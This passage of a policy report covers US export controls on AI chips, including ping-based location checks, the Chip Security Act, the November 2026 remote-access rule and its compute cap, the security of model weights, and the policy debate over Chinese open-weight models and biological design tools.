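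In six months, BIS approved almost twice as many chips for China as smugglers moved in two years on Epoch's median estimate. If companies delivered them all, licensing decisions would affect China's supply more than smuggling. But the committee's records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

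Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that, for now, H200 sales help Chinese companies overcome their shortage of computing power. They see little sign that the sales will achieve their stated purpose of keeping China dependent on American designs.

### Checking where a chip is

A licence would be easier to enforce if someone could later confirm that the chips were still in the right place. In October 2026 CSET assessed five ways of doing this: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria.

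In the ping-based method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The chip uses security features that current models already have to prove its identity. Since the signal has to travel both ways at a limited speed, the delay sets an upper bound on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a reply even from a nearby chip. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a failed check only gives BIS a reason to investigate.

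CSET compared the costs of pings and physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The simulations are strong evidence about which method is better value, but they do not show how many smuggled chips either would find in practice. CSET recommends pings supplemented by a small number of inspections. IAPS's earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up a software-based system would cost under $1 million, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips.

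Avellar would also use video inspections, which are cheaper than sending inspectors but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage. CSET rejects them as not secure enough. Avellar mainly wants video or on-site checks to follow up a suspicious ping, which narrows the disagreement. BIS would already have grounds to suspect fraud by then, and an inspector's visit would be more convincing than a video.

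Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations. Avellar points out that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because the chips are switched off. Pings also do not identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would have the same location whether it served a US company's regional customers or belonged to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. Defeating the checks would cost smugglers money, which should discourage some of them, but CSET considers the size of that effect unknowable.

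### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, who later co-sponsored the Senate's DNA screening bill, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It sets several deadlines for the Commerce Department:

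- Within one year of the act becoming law, Commerce must require a mechanism for checking whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported chip.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule on reporting to BIS when the mechanism cannot rule out diversion, including when there are signs of tampering.
- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms, which it may then make compulsory up to two years later.

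The original bill allowed 180 days for the first two steps. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects to the longer deadlines and to wording that requires only "periodic" inspections. Nuclear inspectors have long understood that they learn less from visits on predictable dates than from unannounced ones.

Commerce would choose the mechanism from options that include inspections, pings and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce chose attestations, it would repeat the main weakness of the 2024 DNA framework.

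The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account. CSET's finding that pings meet its criteria is better evidence of feasibility, since it does not depend on one participant's memory of a private meeting.

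NVIDIA has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids them, but the clause it quotes only prevents the act from being read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. This answers the charge that the law would force companies to install kill switches, but it doesn't ban them. Whether location software would create new security flaws depends on how well the companies write it.

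Foreign customers may also distrust tracked chips and buy from someone else. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. CAIS Action Fund argues instead that BIS could safely approve more exports if it knew where chips were. Both effects are plausible, but the second depends on BIS relaxing other restrictions in return, and the bill's published deadlines include no commitment to do that.

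By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had yet to release the final text on 4 December, so the deadlines and options could still change.

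### The five questions put to chips

Leading models are hard to train without advanced chips, as the shortage among the richest AI companies confirms. Chips matter less for smaller models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and the spread of small, specialised models have already weakened the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

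Far fewer companies design advanced chips than make gene-length DNA. But many more companies assemble or resell servers, and the known smuggling schemes have operated among these intermediaries. Screening by chip designers therefore covers the first sale of nearly every chip, but not later sales.

A chip order shows little about how the chips will be used, so screening depends heavily on identifying the buyer. This is harder for chips than for DNA because the company that places the order may not intend to use them itself. Ownership checks can expose a hidden parent company, but they cannot predict resale.

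Tracking is the only area in which controls on chips could work much better than controls on DNA, because a chip that responds to a ping can confirm its location for as long as it is in use. But the Chip Security Act would not require a way to disable a diverted chip, so BIS might learn that a chip was missing and still have to rely on another country's courts and police to recover it or punish the seller.

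## Cloud computing: checking who rents the chips

BIS checks the buyer of a chip once, before the sale, and has little control over the chip afterwards. A cloud company keeps its chips, so it can repeat its checks while a customer is using them and can end the customer's access within minutes. For years, though, US export rules barely restricted chip rentals. A Chinese company that could not legally buy NVIDIA's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

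The gap came from how BIS interpreted the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A cloud customer receives the results of calculations but no hardware, so BIS did not count the service as an export.

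Chinese companies may now rent about as much computing power as smugglers have supplied. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that they could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips was 660,000. IAPS says the rented chips would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 per cent. That percentage implies China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting, but Epoch's figures imply about 2 million, in which case renting would add only about a third.

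Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

### What a cloud company can see

A small customer opens an account with an email address and a payment card, picks a type of machine from a menu and pays by the hour. A developer that wants thousands of chips negotiates a contract, often for a year or more, and the cloud company may set aside a whole cluster for it. Both customers send software and data over the network, run the job and download the results.

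A cloud company can see a customer's account details, payments and use of chips, as well as which internet addresses the customer connects from and how much data moves between the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could use such records, most of which they already have, to estimate how much computation a job has consumed and whether the customer is training a model or running one. In a large training run, hundreds or thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours.

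These records don't show what a model is for. A company that trains a model to write advertisements can produce much the same pattern of activity as one that trains a model to write malware. The cloud company could learn more by reading the customer's code and data, but customers rent on the understanding that it won't, and some encrypt their work to prevent it. A DNA provider has to read every sequence to make the molecule, but a cloud company can run a customer's work without knowing what it is. Inspection would therefore be an addition to the service, and many customers would object to it.

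### From banking to the cloud

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must do to make money laundering harder. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjusted as the technology changed. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need enough expertise to run the scheme, and other countries would need to adopt similar rules.

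Egan and Heim considered control over renting more precise than control over sales. A government can limit the quantity of rented chips and suspend access to them at any time, but it cannot reduce the number of chips a buyer has after export.

The Commerce Department published a draft rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. It combined two presidential orders. The older one, which President Trump signed in January 2021, was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide where their attacks came from. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, the same order that led to the DNA framework, added reports on AI training. Under the draft, American cloud companies would have had to:

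- verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned the accounts;
- make their foreign resellers do the same;
- report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking;
- certify each year that they were complying.

To identify its foreign customers, a company would have had to question every customer, so the draft would have affected many people who had nothing to do with AI. Because it covered only American companies and their resellers, a customer who disliked the questions could also have gone to a foreign competitor.

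Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the draft rule. This removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the 2021 order still supported the identity checks. When BIS acted on rented chips in November 2026, however, it used export law instead. The new rule requires some data centres to get permission, whereas the draft was mainly a way for the government to learn who was renting.

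### The November 2026 rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 that added the five-country chip licence also covers remote access. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but its details could change because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still collecting comments. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. BIS has to enforce the rule, but the press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

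Under the rule, BIS requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that will rent out too much computing power to certain customers, but the rule doesn't declare renting itself to be an export. The Wiley alert concludes that the older position on cloud services still applies in part, but much more narrowly.

Suppose a company in Malaysia owns 4,000 H100s and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a start-up in Singapore. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published, the company works through several questions.

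The test for cloud customers is the same as for chip buyers, which is whether their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a Shanghai company owns the start-up, the start-up counts as Chinese, even if all its staff work in Singapore. The Malaysian company also cannot ignore a Chinese customer who rents through a reseller.

Data centres must perform "robust due diligence", which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This check is broader than the test for a licence. The Malaysian company apparently has to look for a Chinese minority shareholder, even though a minority stake alone would not make the start-up Chinese under the rule.

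**How much computing power will the customer get?** The licence requirement applies above a total of 12 million TPP. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data as one system. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the Malaysian company would need a licence. Five hundred would be below the threshold, but adding 300 at a linked site would bring the total to about 12.7 million and require a licence.

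No licence is needed if the customer will use the chips for "commercial recommender systems", software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on social media. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security.

The published descriptions leave some doubt about whether the cap applies to each customer or to all customers combined. The rule's introduction refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies would be over the cap if their use is combined, but far below it if each company is counted separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

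Who needs the licence depends on when the data centre takes on the customer. If an exporter knows before shipping the chips that the data centre plans to serve a Chinese customer, the exporter needs the licence. If the data centre finds its Chinese customer later, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer has to apply, even if they had no part in the original sale. This includes someone who buys the chips used. A licence is still required if the chips are put into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with only a little American content does not apply. BIS will decide applications case by case.

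Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one must then stop serving these customers or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot disconnect chips in a Malaysian data centre, but it can stop the operator from buying more. That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to grow, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. For governments that tolerate evasion, BIS mentions import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system.

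The new control gives no special treatment to an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, because the exception for companies with US headquarters belongs to the separate licence for chips going to five countries. The control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas involves none of these, so the rule appears not to stop a Chinese company from renting it.

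### The cap in chips

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the two figures gives its TPP, so the cap in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758

NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the cap.

To see what 758 H100s could do, suppose a customer trains a model on them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40 per cent of the maximum speed is a reasonable assumption:

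758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about seven times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It is a little under a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The comparison with the EU is less reassuring over a longer period, because the American cap limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, while the European threshold counts all the operations that go into a model. A customer at the cap would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 386 days without ever needing a licence. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, yet its TPP stays the same, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation could get there in about 193 days. Few developers would want to wait that long for one model in a field that changes every few months,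 but the cap does not make such a model impossible.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The cluster was 2.7 times the cap of 758 chips, on which the same number of chip-hours would take about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, which would need more time or other chips. The rule therefore still allows a company to train a model that was among the best of 2024. It is a much greater obstacle to matching the leading models of 2026, whose developers need tens of thousands of chips.

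The cap is also low enough to make detection difficult. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 758 chips need roughly one megawatt before cooling. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is detectable partly by pointing to sites of more than 100 megawatts. A site with only enough chips to reach the cap would draw about a hundredth of that power. Nobody could identify it from its electricity use, so BIS has to depend on the data centre's own knowledge of its customers.

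### Small orders that belong together

Like the 50-nucleotide threshold in the new US policy on DNA synthesis, the cap is a number that sellers can apply without judging anyone's intentions. Neither number marks the point where danger begins, since a 51-nucleotide order is almost always harmless, as is most of the work customers do on 800 chips.

Above the screening thresholds, the outcome depends on the content of the order for DNA and usually on the customer's nationality for chips. Software examines the sequence of any DNA order of 50 nucleotides or more, and nearly all orders pass within moments. A chip rental above 12 million TPP requires a licence under this rule if the customer is Chinese, but not if the customer is, say, Indian. The exemption for recommender systems depends instead on the purpose of the work, which cloud companies are badly placed to check, and a customer can use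 the same chips for something else the next day. Without inspection, a data centre operator has little more to go on than the customer's word and some patterns of use.

Both thresholds also depend on someone adding up related orders. In HHS's plum pox example, the provider found the match only by checking all the short pieces together. BIS's rule similarly counts linked data centres as one. But a seller can add up only the orders it receives, so a DNA provider or data centre operator can't include what its customer buys or rents elsewhere.

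Split orders are a smaller problem for AI training than for DNA synthesis. A laboratory can join pieces of DNA from several companies, but chips in unconnected buildings work badly together on a large model because they need to exchange data constantly. If someone joins the buildings with a fast connection, they start to resemble the linked data centres that BIS already counts. Running a finished model is easier to split up because each chip or small group of chips can answer its own users, so many small blocks of capacity are nearly as useful as one large block. The cap is therefore a better barrier to training new models abroad than to running existing ones there.

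### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, deals directly with renting chips. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, arguing that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it is not yet law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending legislation on 4 December.

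The act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to make clear that BIS may regulate remote access to controlled items, but would not itself forbid anyone to rent a chip. The November rule has made the act less urgent but not redundant. BIS can withdraw its own rule as easily as it issued it, and Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. A statute could also give BIS power over services that involve no new shipment of chips, including services from data centres in the United States.

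The main dispute is over which services to include. NIST divides cloud computing into three kinds, and the House and Senate versions differ on which kinds they cover.

| Service | What the customer does | Senate bill (S. 3519) | IAPS's proposal | House bill (H.R. 2683) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Rents machines and runs its own software on them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | Trains or runs a model with tools that the cloud company manages | Not covered | Covered | Appears covered |
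| Software | Uses a finished program over the internet | Not covered | Not required | Appears covered |

IAPS considers the Senate version too narrow. A company barred by the bill from renting bare machines could train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. The objection is convincing because the two services differ mainly in who installs and maintains the software. If a law covered only one, customers would have a reason to switch to the other, and cloud companies would be willing to sell it.

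Including software is a much larger step, because it could give BIS authority over who may use American AI models through the internet, even if the user never controls a chip. IAPS warns that a broad definition could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. But it doesn't see this as a reason to leave software out, because Congress could set clear limits in the law on what BIS may control. Without such limits, officials may stretch other powers to cover AI models.

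The Senate bill also covers fewer countries than the November rule, which applies to more than 20. It names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with Hong Kong and Macau. However, it covers any item on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive goods and technology, not just AI chips. IAPS supports this broader scope. Limiting the law to AI computing power would reduce the risk of unintended effects on engineers who remotely use other controlled products, such as chip design software.

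### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Checking a large cloud customer is cheap compared with the value of the contract. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for 90 days would cost about $4.9 million. If lawyers charged $50,000 to trace the customer's owners, that would add about 1 per cent. By comparison, a manual check can add a fifth to the cost of a small DNA order. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to checking large cloud customers than to screening DNA orders, provided the threshold exempts small customers.

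Lost data-centre business is a more serious cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is a rough early figure. Some of the delayed contracts may go ahead once BIS grants a licence, and other customers may rent the chips instead, since demand for advanced chips still exceeds supply. But operators who planned their buildings around Chinese customers will bear much of the disruption, even though they broke no clear rule in planning that way.

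How much privacy customers lose depends on what a government wants to know. A data centre operator can establish who owns a customer and count the chips it rents without reading any of its data. The 2024 draft would have required identity checks on many small customers, while the November rule concentrates on those renting hundreds of chips, who are mostly companies. The recommender exemption is more intrusive to check, because a customer that wants to use it may have to prove what it is computing, and the operator may have to inspect the work to be sure. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a middle course, in which the cloud company classifies work from patterns of use. This could distinguish training a model from running one, but it would be much harder to show from the outside that a model only recommends products.

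Strict checks could also drive customers away from American technology. Under the 2024 draft, customers could have switched to foreign cloud companies that offered the same NVIDIA chips without the checks. The November rule applies to whoever rents out the chips, so a Malaysian or Brazilian company has the same obligations as an American one. A Chinese customer's main alternatives are Chinese-designed chips and H200s bought under licence and installed in China.

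The second alternative exposes a tension in US policy. BIS now restricts renting an H200 in Malaysia, where the data centre could cut the customer off, yet it has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, where nobody answerable to Washington could stop their use. If Egan and Heim are right that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, a rule that persuades Chinese companies to own their chips could reduce US influence over those companies. SemiAnalysis expects a partial shift of this kind, with Chinese developers training models at home and running them overseas. The effect is probably limited for now because Beijing has held up large imports of the H200 and China is short of advanced chips, but it would grow if either of those things changed.

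### How renting fares on the five questions

Only companies that cannot buy chips find it hard to do without renting them. The cloud is therefore a weak screening point on its own, but a useful one alongside controls on chip sales. Similarly, screening by DNA providers would achieve less if every laboratory had an unrestricted benchtop synthesizer.

A few large American companies dominate cloud computing, but the customers who most concern BIS may not use them. Megaspeed was a specialised regional company, and anyone with enough money, electricity and chips can start another. Because BIS attached the duties to the chips, it does not have to find every such company before regulating it. On paper, the rule covers nearly all advanced chips in foreign data centres. It is not yet known how many operators will check their customers, because the first deadline has not arrived. The published parts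 of the rule do not provide for routine tests like the red-teaming that NIST is to carry out on DNA suppliers.

An order for computing power shows its size and duration but almost nothing about its purpose. However, a cloud provider can identify its customer more easily than a DNA provider can. A contract for hundreds of chips usually involves negotiations, credit checks and months of payments, whereas a DNA provider may know its customer only from a web form. A determined buyer can still make its true ownership hard to uncover.

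The cloud's greatest strength as a screening point is that the cloud company can withdraw access after granting it. If the company discovers halfway through a training run that a customer gave a false identity, it can stop the run that day. Once training is finished, however, the customer can download the model's weights and close the account, and cutting off access no longer keeps them from using the model.

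## Model weights: files that can be copied

A customer who has trained a model in the cloud can take it away on a hard drive. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and a half to download at one gigabit a second. Anyone who holds a model's weights can make another copy for almost nothing and keep the original, whereas NVIDIA has to have every chip manufactured and a DNA provider has to synthesise every order. After a public release, new users can get the file from earlier ones, so they don't need to go through a seller.

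### More like a genome than a DNA order

The closest match in biology to model weights is a published genome sequence. Anyone can download the genomes of many organisms, including viruses, from public databases such as GenBank without giving a reason. The SARS-CoV-2 genome has about as many letters as a short story. DNA synthesis screening leaves this information public and applies when someone wants to turn a sequence into a molecule, which takes a provider or a benchtop synthesizer, and then a person with laboratory skills.

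The match is weaker at this second step, because running a model takes only compute. DeepSeek-V3 fits in the memory of one server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, and many smaller models run on a laptop. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the server would cost $24 an hour to rent. Its eight chips are about 1 per cent of the November 2026 cap on renting to Chinese companies. A cloud company would have little reason to notice such a small customer.

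Someone who uses a model to design a dangerous protein still needs to have the DNA made, which gives a provider a chance to stop them. Hacking involves no such step. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source AI tool running on a DeepSeek model. If that model was a downloaded copy, no company could have refused the attacker access to it.

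### Guarding closed weights

Developers of closed models try to keep the weights to themselves, much as the two laboratories that still hold smallpox virus guard their samples. But developers have to load the weights onto working machines to earn money from them, whereas the samples can stay locked in a freezer. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists five settings in which RAND found that weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public API access and installation on a customer's premises.

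*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual yardstick for the security of weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them and defines five security levels, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Developers need several kinds of defence, because even excellent software security does little to stop an employee from copying the weights to a hard drive. Much of the report's advice, as SecurityWeek summarises it, is to limit who and what can access the weights and to make them harder to copy out. The size of the file also helps a little. If a developer capped outgoing data at 10 megabits a second, a file as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take six days to copy out, giving staff time to notice.

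In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

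Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is better evidence, because a company gains little by admitting to weak security. In it, Anthropic said its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer had good enough security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The company says it is investing heavily to close the gap. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies could do much more and should be required to. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA to help it resist foreign spies.

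Even if the weights file were perfectly protected, a rival who learned the ideas behind the model could train a similar one without stealing anything else. According to a later RAND report, those ideas are harder to protect than the weights because they are spread across so many people and documents.

### The export licence that never applied

The United States once wrote a rule on exporting closed weights but never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also contained the worldwide licensing scheme for chips, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of some closed models to a broad set of countries, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The requirement covered models trained with at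 least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A customer renting chips at the November 2026 cap would need more than ten years to train such a model.

BIS would have reviewed every licence application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). But companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could have moved their weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries, so an American developer could still have served European customers from a data centre in Europe. BIS also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad, which mattered because a licence requirement would not have stopped theft.

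The rule exempted open-weight models, since licensing a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computation had gone into it, so a strong open release from any country would have narrowed the licence's scope. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that China's leading models were generally thought to be about seven months behind America's. If open models lag by a similar amount, the licence would have protected each new American model for roughly seven months.

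Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that restricts chip rentals. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission also removed the export classification for model weights.

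### Chinese open weights in American products

Nobody has a reliable count of how many American companies use Chinese open-weight models. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported on 20 November 2026 that use was already widespread but hard to track. They call the three companies they studied "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

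Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor a third company, DoorDash, had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so there was no sale to screen.

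The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that Chinese models dominate worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, two popular sites for finding and running models. The rankings do not give a separate US share, and they miss companies that run a copy privately.

The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

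- start an American open-weight initiative;
- set a standard for where models come from;
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The proposed bar on contract work, like the federal policy on synthetic DNA, sets conditions for people who want government money. But a contractor may not know which model is inside the software it buys, and it has no public list to check like the one a university will have for its DNA suppliers. As the chairmen point out, a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The bill of materials is meant to solve this, but it depends on each company in the chain honestly reporting what it used.

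The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that American telephone companies bought cheaply and that Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. The comparison is a useful warning about dependence, but it probably overstates how hard it would be to switch. The chairmen write that replacing models can take months, whereas replacing the Huawei equipment meant physically removing it from networks across the country.

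A bar on use would also do little about deliberate misuse, because federal contracting rules would not deter a hacker. According to the committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had decided five months earlier that it was too dangerous for general release. The committees add that removing an open model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in compute.

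### The case for openness

In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledge that companies may choose these models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater scope for customisation. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices of the few American companies that sell the leading closed models.

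Having the weights makes a company less dependent on the developer. Its copy keeps working if the developer raises prices or goes out of business, and customer data can stay on computers the company chooses. This independence may not extend to future models. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither step would disable copies that companies already have.

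Researchers gain the most from openness, because they can examine a model, test its developer's claims and retrain it for their own subject. Scientists objected when Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) describes an open letter in which they complained that even the journal's peer reviewers had not received the code. Users could submit only ten jobs a day. The scientists also warned that other groups would waste time building their own version, as had already happened with AlphaFold 2.

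In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Palantir and IBM signed a letter supporting open weights (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*). NVIDIA has a commercial reason to support open models because it sells chips to people who run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones, but its chief executive wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). The disagreement is therefore mostly about which capabilities are too dangerous to release and who should decide.

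### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that predict or design biological molecules such as proteins. Academic groups develop many of them and usually publish the weights. Controls on chips and cloud computing would miss some of the most capable ones because they take so little computation to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ operations. AlphaFold 3 exceeded that threshold, with 1.38 × 10²³. RFdiffusion, which can design entirely new proteins, used only 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. A single server with eight H100s could perform that many operations in under a day at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed for the cloud cap.

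Some biosecurity experts want managed access, in which a developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the tool, usually through an API. The developer could then monitor requests and prevent users from training the model further. Rivera concluded in a September 2025 paper published by EBRC that managed access was not yet the right control for most tools. Academic groups cannot afford to run the servers and are poorly equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy. Specialists also had not agreed on which capabilities were dangerous enough to justify the restriction.

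EBRC has an interest in this conclusion because its field depends on open tools, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. Rivera expects riskier tools soon and suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host them, with different levels of access depending on a user's institution and stated purpose. Researchers would then go through something like the screening for customers who order a sequence of concern, but before designing a molecule instead of when ordering the DNA.

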